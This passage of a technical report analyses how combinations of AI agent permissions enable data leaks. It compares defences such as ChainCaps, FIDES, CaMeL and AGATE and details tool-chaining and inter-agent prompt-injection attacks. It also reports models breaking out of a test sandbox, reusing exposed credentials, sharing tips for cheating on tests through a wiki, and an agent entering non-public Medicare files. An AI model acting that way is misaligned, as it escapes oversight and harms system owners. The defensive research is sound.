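Suppose the assistant can email outsiders only after an employee approves the message. The leak then requires a fourth condition, *a*, which is that the employee approves a harmful message. The minimal harmful set becomes {*m*, *s*, *e*, *a*}, so the company can grant *m*, *s* and *e* for the bank's question as long as *a* never holds. But *a* isn't a permission that the company can withhold. It is ruled out only if the employee catches every harmful message, so it resembles the condition that the model follows planted text.

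The system must also verify that the approval is real. In Iyer and Babu's design, a risky tool stays hidden until the record of the task contains the required confirmation, such as a confirmed recipient. Only a trusted step, such as the user's own click, may add the confirmation. When they allowed planted text to forge the confirmation, the defence failed. Their design also doesn't prevent the agent from misusing a tool after a genuine approval, for example by putting the wrong figures in a message.

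People become less careful about permission requests when they get many of them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97 percent. These high rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence: testers refused about 17 percent of them early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

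Even with a second approver, about 75 percent of harmful requests would get through (0.864 × 0.864), assuming each approver independently catches 13.6 percent, the overall rate in that test.

Many users also turn off prompts themselves. Anthropic found that 62 percent had either used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. After that click, *a* is no longer a separate condition for those commands.

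People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that asking once about a whole task's permissions is better than asking about every call. It doesn't show that users would spot an attack, because they may have rejected many of those plans to get a different approach to the work.

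Zhu and colleagues' system asks in this way, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use it still asked for confirmation 18 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the type of user. Parkinson and colleagues propose combining related requests. In their simulated attack, the owner sees a single request for access to 22 private repositories during a task that only involves summarising issues, which looks much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts. They also want the program that issues permissions to explain the request, because an attacker may control the agent's own explanation.

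For the bank's question, the employee should see the recipient's address, the exact salary and the name of the person who earns it, all taken from the company's records. An employee who gets one such request a week may well check it properly. If there are fifty a day, the company will need controls that work while the assistant is running and don't depend on someone reading each message.

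## Can a combination be broken while the agent keeps all its tools?

No fixed grant lets the office assistant safely answer the bank's question about pay, because answering it requires *m*, *s* and *e*. But besides permissions, the leak requires salary data to travel from the files to an outsider. If we count this flow as a further condition, *x*, the minimal harmful sets become {*w*, *s*, *x*} and {*m*, *s*, *e*, *x*}. A system that reliably prevents *x* breaks both sets while letting the assistant keep all its tools.

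This approach is called information-flow control, which the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces to work by Denning in 1976. The software records where each piece of data entered the agent's work (its source), then checks the data where it takes effect or leaves the system (the sink). For the assistant, the salary files are a source, and outgoing mail and web requests are sinks. The same mail tool can then send a supplier a delivery date but not the salary table.

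### Budgets that can only shrink

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an agent much like the office assistant. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The company allows each of these calls and nobody attacks the agent, but salary data still leaves the company.

ChainCaps gives every value a budget, which is the set of sinks it may still reach. A sink can be as narrow as one folder or one web address. For each tool, the company writes a manifest, which declares the budgets of the data the tool brings in, the sinks it can use and the largest budget its results may have. When tool *t* turns the values *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ into a result *y*, the budget of the result is:

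B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ B(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is the tool's own limit. The result can reach only the sinks that appear in every set on the right. Suppose the assistant summarises the salary file together with some public news:

| Value or limit | Sinks |
|---|---|
| Salary file | Show to the employee |
| Public news | Show to the employee, send over the web |
| Summarising tool's limit | Show to the employee, send over the web |
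| Summary of both | Show to the employee |

The assistant can show the summary to the employee. If it tries to put the summary into a web request, ChainCaps blocks the call. The assistant could still send a summary of the news alone in a web request.

No chain of tools can add a sink, because every value's budget lies inside the starting budget of every source that contributed to it. This is true of data fresh from a source. If it is true of a tool's inputs, it is also true of the result, because an intersection contains nothing that is missing from any of its parts, so it stays true however many tools the agent chains together. A value's budget can therefore only shrink as the value passes through more tools, unlike the closure of an agent's permissions, which can only grow as the agent gains more of them. ChainCaps allows a call only if the sink is in the budget of every value that contributed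 to it, so every original source must have allowed that sink from the start.

The rule requires knowing which values contributed to a message, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used to write a sentence. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole context. Each time the model reads something, ChainCaps intersects this budget with that item's budget, and it applies the result to everything the model writes afterward. This is safe, but it also blocks harmless messages. Once the assistant has opened the salary file, for example, it can't send a supplier a delivery date in the same session, because the message might contain salary figures.

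### How well the budgets worked

Jiang and colleagues built ChainCaps as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers and needs no changes to either. They tested it on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks, running each three times with and without the proxy. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reached their goal.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
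|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

These percentages imply that about 24 of the 840 attack runs still succeeded with the proxy in place. The intersection rule contributed most to blocking attacks. On a separate set of recorded attacks, removing this rule lowered the share blocked by 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for removing the context budget. The proxy typically added 0.13 milliseconds to a tool call, a negligible delay.

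ChainCaps also blocked all 14 attempts by testers to get around its rules, for example by "washing" a budget or misusing an exception. With so few attempts, the true success rate of such attacks could still be almost one in five.

The high completion rates for ordinary work come from only 26 tasks. In harder harmless scenarios, the false-alarm rate was 45 percent, and resetting the context budget between tasks reduced it to 20 percent. A company whose agent mixes confidential and public work all day should expect results closer to those in the harder scenarios.

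Everything also depends on the manifests. With manifests written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack in a separate test and completed all the ordinary tasks. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9 percent of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3 percent and completed only half of the ordinary tasks, so careless declarations made the agent both less safe and less useful. (All these attack figures are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests a small test.)

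Jiang and colleagues provide a program that catches common mistakes, such as a limit that covers every web address, but it cannot detect a supplier's deliberate omissions. About a tenth of public MCP tools have descriptions that don't match their code, so a company that copies its manifests from the descriptions would copy some of those errors.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

A budget restricts where data may go, but some harms involve no restricted data. For example, a web page could make the assistant send customers false payment instructions. ChainCaps could stop this only if the company barred all web text from outgoing mail. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, handles it more directly by also tracking whether data is trustworthy.

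Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The secrecy label can be a list of people who may read the data, and the trust label records whether an attacker could have written it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both. A mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules:

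- The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the choice to take it.
- A message may carry data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The first rule stops the assistant from sending the false payment instructions, because the decision to send them came from a web page. The second rule prevents the salary leak even if a planted instruction has taken over the assistant.

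Lists of permitted readers can also block the route through the payroll clerk. In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If the clerk emails the salary table to the employee, only those two may read it, so the assistant cannot forward it to an attacker. Labeling only the salary files would not block this route, because the clerk's reply reaches the assistant as ordinary mail.

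Under the two rules, a simple agent can take no consequential action after reading one email from a stranger, because its context takes on the most restrictive labels of everything it has read. FIDES avoids this by storing restricted text in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. If the user asks for the latest three emails to go to a colleague, the model can pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading it. If the user wants a summary, a second model with no tools reads the emails and puts the summary in another variable. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023.

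An instruction planted in one of the emails can still distort the summary, for example by making it empty, but it cannot determine who receives the summary.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two companies have different salary files but are otherwise identical, and their agents make the same series of tool calls. Explicit secrecy means an outsider would receive the same data from both. If the salary figures affected which calls the agent made, explicit secrecy does not cover what the outsider might learn from those calls. A stronger property, noninterference, covers that too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any public action after the agent had read anything secret.

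### What the labels cost

AgentDojo is a common prompt injection benchmark with four suites that simulate office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. Each suite pairs ordinary tasks with planted instructions, so researchers can measure both safety and usefulness. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The task figures in the table are unweighted averages of their results across the four suites when nobody attacked the agent. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

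| Agent | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Simple agent, with checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, with or without the variables, but the simple agent then completed only half as many tasks. FIDES recovered some of that loss. With o1, which reasons better, its lead over the simple agent with checks rose from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some of the remaining loss occurred because the models used variables poorly, which better models should do less often. The rest came from tasks that the rules forbid by design, such as the many banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and do what it says.

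Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. The zero in the table therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it is little evidence of how often a company would get them right.

Microsoft added FIDES to its agent development kit in May 2026 as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the kit treats results from any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. This is the most permissive default, so a developer who forgets to label a mail tool removes the protection without any warning. Microsoft is considering a stricter default. ChainCaps instead blocks unknown sinks, which it recognises by keywords in a tool's name and description. In a test on a collection of tools, keyword matching caught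 every sink but also raised many false alarms.

The choice of rules affects an agent's usefulness as much as the system that enforces them does. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo, using the same enforcement software and the benchmark's own tool filter. The agent completed 33.2 percent of ordinary tasks under FIDES's rules and 62.5 percent under rules based on where the data came from. With the tool filter alone, it completed 83.7 percent.

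### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs a fact from an email or a web page, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it. A planted instruction can change the extracted fact but cannot add a step to the plan.

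An attacker can cause harm just by changing a fact the agent relies on. Suppose the agent plans to read a chat channel, find Bob's email address and send him the time of a meeting. If an attacker posts their own address as Bob's, they receive the message even though every step runs as planned. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking, because the attacker keeps the expected tool and changes only a detail such as the recipient or the amount.

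CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, short functions written by the company inspect the tags and allow or refuse the call. For Bob's message, a function could refuse the call if the address came from the chat channel. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", which is another use of the word.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports CaMeL's headline result, that it solved 77 percent of tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking suite with two newer models. Their results show how much each half of CaMeL's design contributes. The suite has 144 task-attack pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs a call the plan would never include, such as a payment during a task that only summarises transactions. The fixed plan usually stops these attacks. In the other 47, the plan already contains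 a call the attacker could use.

With the tag checks off, attacks succeeded in five of the 622 attacked runs in the security results. With the checks on, none succeeded in 588 runs. (The totals differ because some attacked runs did not finish.) But the checks also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed by almost half, from 32 and 34 out of 48 for the two models to 18 for both. On this suite, the fixed plan provided nearly all the protection, and the checks stopped the last few attacks. The attacks were ready-made, though, and an attacker who studied the plans and targeted the values in them might succeed much more often without the checks.

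Banking is an unusually hard test for an agent that follows a plan written in advance. Costa and colleagues found that in 44 percent of banking tasks the right steps depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5 percent in the office suite. Planning in advance can also be slow. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an unprotected agent, while their own system, ToolFence, took 1.6 times as long.

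ToolFence lets the agent plan as it goes and checks where each important detail came from. With the model Qwen3-max, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2 percent to zero, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by only 2 percentage points. However, when the agent needs a step that the original authorisation doesn't cover, a separate language model decides whether to allow it, so part of the protection again depends on a model's judgment.

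### A leak through a branch that never runs

CaMeL came without a proof that its tags catch every flow, and Garby and colleagues found one that they miss. It is a version of an example from the 1970s. Suppose a plan contains these lines, and the account balance is secret:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > limit: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
```

If the balance is above the limit, the third line sets `tmp` to false and CaMeL tags it as secret. The fourth line does nothing, so `rich` stays true and untagged, and the last line sends the email. If the balance is below the limit, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. Whoever is waiting for the email learns whether the balance is above the limit, although no secret tag reached the mail tool. CaMeL tags a variable only when a line changes it, so it misses information revealed by a line that did not run.

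An outsider can't easily put such lines into a plan that the model writes before reading anything untrusted. But Nikolaou and colleagues say one of CaMeL's strengths is that its policies can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupted, and this gap weakens that protection. Garby and colleagues found another gap in the loop that restarts a failed plan. That loop runs outside the part of the program that tracks tags. Whether a check blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that keeps retrying could extract the secret one bit at a time.

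They built a small programming language, LLMbda, that rules out flaws of this kind. Every value carries a label, every operation passes the label on, and a computer-checked proof establishes noninterference for any agent written in the language. A program can still leak a little information through whether it finishes, and the guarantee assumes that the company has labelled its sources correctly.

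Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that checks CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the plan could take and tests each one against the company's rules. If a path breaks a rule, the program describes it to the planning model, which can write a better plan. For Bob's message, the program could reject the plan before the agent read the chat. It simplifies loops cautiously, so it may also reject some safe plans.

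### Separate checks on authority and origin

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one record of how authority passed from the user to the agent and its sub-agents, and a separate record of how content moved between documents, memory and tools. Whenever the agent calls a tool, the system consults both to check who authorised the call and where its data came from.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues built a similar system in *AGATE* (2026). In their opening example, an agent reads a maintenance guide with instructions to copy a "deployment check" from a file into a DNS record, a public entry that helps computers find a website. The "check" is actually the server's password. The agent may well be allowed to update DNS records, so only a check on where the value came from would stop the leak.

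AGATE accepts authority only from the company's settings or from a real approval in the software around the agent, so text in a document saying that the user approved something has no effect. An approval covers one exact request and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. To check where outgoing text came from, AGATE records short stretches of the text the agent reads and looks for them in outgoing calls. It uses no language model to check authority or origins.

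Legitimate work often copies text too. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE refused at least one call. Of the eight refusals, five blocked legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two came from false matches on file names, and one correctly applied the company's rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the agent still finished these tasks, so the failure rate is unknown.

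Text matching also misses anything the agent rewords. In one test, the agent was to delete mail permanently only if the user had given standing permission, and an attacker had planted a forged permission in a memory file. AGATE refused a call because the call's data matched text from a registered source. The agent then got past the check by rewording the details, and a later call to the deletion tool went through. The tool was simulated, so no real mail was lost.

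A language model can easily reword what it reads, which is a problem for any system that tracks data. ChainCaps still covers reworded text because it restricts everything the model writes after reading something confidential, but this also blocks unrelated messages. AGATE blocks fewer unrelated messages but misses paraphrases. FIDES and CaMeL can avoid this tradeoff by keeping the text away from the model that plans the work, but that model then has to plan without knowing what the text contains.

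It is unclear how many attacks AGATE prevents. The agent made the targeted type of call in all 12 business scenarios on a platform where AGATE only recorded its findings, and in two of the 12 on a platform where AGATE could block calls. Zhang and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to AGATE, because the platforms also differed in other ways and some of the calls were legitimate.

### Releasing restricted data

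Answering the bank's question sends salary data to an outsider, which is the flow *x* that these systems forbid. The company needs an exception that allows the release of one figure to one recipient.

ChainCaps uses a signed token that an attacker cannot forge. The token works only once, for a specific request and for data with a specific history. As with a narrowed grant, an employee still has to choose the salary record and the bank's address.

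Microsoft's software kit can instead respond to a blocked call by asking a person to approve it, showing them the tool and the label that caused the block. This gives the person more reason to look closely than an ordinary permission prompt does, but the reliability of the approval still depends on their judgment.

Another option is to limit the second model's output to very little information. Costa and colleagues let it return a yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. Suppose the user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of the latest emails requests a meeting. The planning model receives only a yes or no, and the details go to the calendar in a variable. A company could decide that a yes or no is safe enough to influence such an action. Costa and colleagues did not include this restriction in their AgentDojo tests.

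Small releases of information can add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole-number salary below about a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Claude's web tool leaked a user's name in a similar way, one letter at a time. A designer who limits the size of each answer therefore needs to limit the number of answers too.

Garby and colleagues let the model mark a piece of untrusted data in its plan as acceptable for a sensitive call, which they call endorsement. The model writes these endorsements before it reads any outside text. On the banking suite, endorsement raised the number of completed tasks from 30 to 36 out of 48 with one model and from 26 to 31 with another. Endorsement relaxes only the trust label, so the secrecy guarantee still holds.

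Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both pairing the same task with the same attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but so does the genuine payment, because the labels record only that the instructions came from the file, which is true of both real and false bills. CaMeL's threat model excludes this attack.

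### Flows outside the checks

An outsider can sometimes learn a secret from an agent's behaviour even when no message contains it. Suppose the assistant arranges a meeting with an outside tax adviser for every employee who earns above a certain amount. The adviser can learn something about each employee's pay from the invitation. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from which calls the agent makes, their order or timing, or the size of its network traffic. ChainCaps makes no claim about such hidden channels either.

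ChainCaps also misses some effects because it inspects only the calls that pass between the agent and its tools. If the agent writes a script and runs it later, ChainCaps can inspect the command that starts the script but not everything the script does. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps used scripts, chains of shell commands or planted instructions. Jiang and colleagues suggest inspecting such activity in the operating system or monitoring the network. A company could also treat the command line as a tool that can reach every sink, and refuse to run commands once confidential data is in the agent's context. That would be safe but would rule out a lot of ordinary programming work.

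Zhang and colleagues observed one effect about 25 seconds after the tool that caused it had finished, and their system had no record of the effect. A check made when the tool is called can still prevent such an effect by blocking the call, but it cannot detect an unexpected one.

Blocking one kind of tool may also shift attacks to another. In a deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, attack chains that worked through a read channel rose from 3 to 8 after the channel for running commands was narrowed. Zhang and colleagues caution that they did not compare the same attacks before and after the change, so the figures don't show how many attacks switched channels. The increase is still a reason to check tools that appear to be read-only, such as the assistant's web tool.

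## When does an agent find a route that nobody listed?

The proof that blocking sets work requires a complete list of harmful combinations. The office assistant's first list was incomplete because nobody had thought of the payroll clerk. Analysts can also miss a combination when a tool does more than its name suggests, when a series of harmless-looking requests adds up to a harmful one, or when a new model can do things the old one couldn't.

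### Tools that can do almost anything

Suppose the company gives the office assistant a fifth permission, *x*, to write programs and run them on a computer with disk and network access. (The letter now stands for this permission, not for a flow of data.) A program can download a web page and print it for the assistant to read, so it can bring in a planted instruction. It can also open the salary files, if they are on a disk it can reach, and send their contents to any web address. To include *x* in the closure calculation, the analyst has to add two rules:

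- *x* → *w*
- *x* → *s*

Because {*w*, *s*} is harmful, {*x*} is now harmful on its own. If the payroll clerk still doesn't mail out salary figures, the minimal harmful sets are {*x*}, {*w*, *s*} and {*m*, *s*, *e*}. Every blocking set therefore contains *x*, and the minimal ones are {*x*, *s*}, {*x*, *w*, *m*} and {*x*, *w*, *e*}. Of the 32 subsets of the five permissions, 21 are harmful, including all 16 that contain *x*.

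The list is still correct but much less useful. Removing *s* used to protect the salaries, but it no longer does while the assistant has *x*. A company that needs the assistant to run code cannot use any of the blocking sets.

An administrator may also fail to recognise *x*. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave agents a single tool, meant only for checking whether another computer responds. The tool passed the model's text to the command line, where a second command can follow the first, so the agents could also run programs. All three models tested passed on a hostile command, whether it came from the user or from a planted document.

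A programmer can fix that tool by making it accept only valid addresses. Other tools are harder to fix because they are built around programs with powerful options. For example, a common file-search program can run another program on each file it finds. Agents with this kind of tool were also vulnerable with all three models.

### Does a sandbox restore the separate conditions?

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. With a sandbox, the company can replace *x* with two narrower permissions:

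- *n*: the assistant's programs can use the network
- *k*: the assistant's programs can open the salary files

The formula for the leak then becomes:

Harm = (*m* OR *w* OR *n*) AND (*s* OR *k*) AND (*e* OR *w* OR *n*)

The minimal blocking sets are {*s*, *k*}, {*m*, *w*, *n*} and {*e*, *w*, *n*}. The company can let the assistant run code again if it removes everything in one of these sets. If it removes *e*, *w* and *n*, the assistant can still analyse the salary table with a program it writes and show the result to an employee. Removing *k* without *s* would not help, because the assistant could open the files with its ordinary tool and paste the figures into a program.

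So a sandbox restores the separate conditions if it really removes *n* or *k*. In July 2026, a sandbox failed to do this. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark of their maximum hacking skill. To get the solution, the models broke out of their test environment and connected to the internet, which they had no permission to use, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They then accessed Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work.

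A boundary can also be wider than its designers intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave agents permission to attack only a simulated network, but left them with open internet access and did not tell them how they could use it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, looking for a way into the simulated network, reused a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly exposed. No software enforced the limit AISI had set, so the model did not have to break out of anything.

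### Harmless requests that add up

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, September 2025) presents a program that plans attacks as series of two to six tool calls, in which only the last call is harmful. In the opening example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to clear out old archives to save disk space. Each request sounds like tidying up, but the last one destroys the only remaining copy.

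The program plans a series of calls, runs each one in a simulated environment, and repairs any that fail. It then writes a friendly conversation that leads up to the last call. The agent under test receives this conversation as if it had already taken part in it, and the program has up to three more messages to get the agent to make the harmful call. The test therefore measures whether an agent will finish a harmful series, but not whether it would have started one.

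Li and colleagues assume that the attacker is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's account, and knows the agent's tools and data. They ran 483 cases on each of eight models, and the attack succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on average. The rate was 93.4 percent for GPT-4.1 and lowest, at 77.8 percent, for Magistral Small, which sometimes lacked the skill to complete the task. Agents recognised and refused the attack in under 4 percent of cases.

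These numbers overstate how much the chains mattered. On 390 of the cases, the researchers also asked for the harmful result in a single message with no earlier conversation. That worked 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent for the full method, so the chains helped, but most of the attacks would have worked without them. GPT-4.1 also planned the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded, and the researchers say that people and other models still need to check its judgments.

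Attackers without inside knowledge did much worse. In a test of 32 tasks with real MCP servers for files and web browsing, the attacking program saw only the tools' descriptions and had to discover everything else. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with a prepared chain and 12.5 percent without one. Li and colleagues treat these results as a lower bound for real attacks and the simulated results as an upper bound.

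*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) developed the method further. Its benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments and covers five kinds of long attack, including tool chaining. The attacking program has up to 20 turns for a chain and rewrites its messages when it stops making progress. The table compares chaining with persuasion, in which the attacker tries to talk the agent into the whole harmful task. It also shows how well chaining worked against two defences, a safety reminder in the agent's instructions and a classifier that looks for hostile messages.

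| Model | Persuasion | Chaining | Chaining, with reminder | Chaining, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Gemini-3 | 46.2% | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| Claude-4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

Claude 4.5 resisted persuasion in almost three-quarters of cases but chaining in only about a quarter. The classifier helped more than the reminder with every model, but close to half or more of the attacks still got through. All of these models are old, and newer ones may do better.

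Prompts written to counter chains quickly became less effective. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weigh the possible harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. This reduced the success rate of the attacker's first message from 87.4 to 58.6 percent, but the rate was back up to 86.7 percent by the third message. A set of guidelines based on earlier attacks remained more effective, with a final attack success rate of 78.1 percent.

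In both studies, the chaining attacks come from a malicious user, but the office assistant's attacker is an outsider who can only plant text. Jiang and colleagues tested this case with planted instructions spread over several steps, each with a plausible link to the user's task. These attacks succeeded 21.5 percent of the time against GPT-5.1, compared with about 2 percent for a single planted message. Neither kind worked against Claude 4.5.

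Chains of this sort defeat any defence that judges one request at a time, including a person who approves each call separately, but they don't defeat an analysis of permissions. An agent that can delete any file can destroy the document in one call, so permission to delete is a minimal harmful set by itself, however the attacker words the requests. The analysis can still miss a route if the analyst writes the conditions too narrowly. For example, if the company only forbids the agent to delete that particular document, the agent can move the only copy into the archive and then delete the archive. A label that passed from the document to anything made from it would let the rule cover the archive too.

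### Getting someone else to do it

An agent may also reach a harmful result by asking another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues tested 18 models in three arrangements, each time with the aim of getting malware to run on the computer that hosted the agent:

| Arrangement | Models that ran the malware |
|---|---|
| A malicious user asks an agent that can run commands | 17 of 18 |
| That agent reads a document with a hidden instruction | 15 of 18 |
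| A first agent reads the document and asks a second agent to run the command | 18 of 18 |

In the last arrangement, the first agent had no tool for running commands, and the second had no contact with the user or with outside documents. A review of the first agent alone would have found nothing that could run malware. Three models refused the command in at least one other arrangement but ran it when another agent asked them to.

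A model counted as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once in up to 18 attempts, so the table doesn't show how often each attack works. With the most effective wording, the attack through a second agent worked on every model. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first one's instructions, which probably made it less likely to refuse. The model versions tested date from November 2024 to July 2025.

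The result supports pooling the permissions of agents that can talk to each other. It also suggests that a second agent with a narrow tool can sometimes block an attack. When the second agent could only check whether a computer responds, the attack failed with all three models tested, because the second agent picked out the address and dropped the hostile command. The tool itself did not provide this protection, since it had let the command through when there was only one agent. With the file-search tool, the attack succeeded even through a second agent.

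The helper can be outside the company. After OpenAI's models left their test environment in July, they found an application on the public internet that let anyone run code without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*. They also used exposed login details to enter at least four other services, where they stored data and passed it on. An analyst would have had trouble listing these tools in advance, because an agent with web access can use whatever strangers have left open.

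Agents can also find routes to each other that nobody listed. Cutting every message channel between two agents doesn't remove the condition *c*, that they can exchange data, if one can change a page that the other can read. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in the tests that OpenAI was giving them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* concludes that companies can't treat supposedly read-only web access as a complete boundary.

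### A list made for a weaker model

Some routes work only for an agent with enough skill. Suppose the office assistant has *w* but not *s*, and its web tool can reach the payroll server, which has an unnoticed flaw. A model that can find and exploit the flaw can get the salary data through *w*, so the analyst should add the rule *w* → *d*, which makes {*w*} harmful on its own. The analyst can leave the rule out for a model that lacks this skill.

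If the company later switches to a more skilled model, the list will be out of date even though the permissions stay the same. Soundcomber similarly used speech recognition in place of a phone permission. Adding a rule never shrinks the closure, so assuming an attacker controls the agent, greater skill can make a safe set of permissions harmful but not the reverse.

AI models became much better at hacking in 2026. AISI tests this skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. In December, it reported results on a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

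Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for privileged work. AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but AISI deliberately left one out of this range. The models started on a machine with network access but no accounts in the company. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, with no advice on how to do it.

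| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent in this set-up. The models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

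The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions available to the public. Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks. A security team might well notice an intruder who takes 15 hours. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

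The models' starting position was also better than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. This makes the result weaker evidence about the network as planned, but it also illustrates how hard it is to list every route. The mistake was there even though AISI spent five months on the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

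The jump from no successes to nothing but successes probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because a run counts only if it reaches the end. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a more gradual rise on a set of challenges that use real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
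| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra could do much more than its predecessor, but it still couldn't reach some targets. An analyst can't safely assume that later models will also fail to reach them, since GPT-5.6 Sol's failure at Zero Energy would have been a poor basis for predicting what the next model could do.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government website. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) says the agent was researching the cost of public healthcare. Anyone can download the site's statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without an account. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

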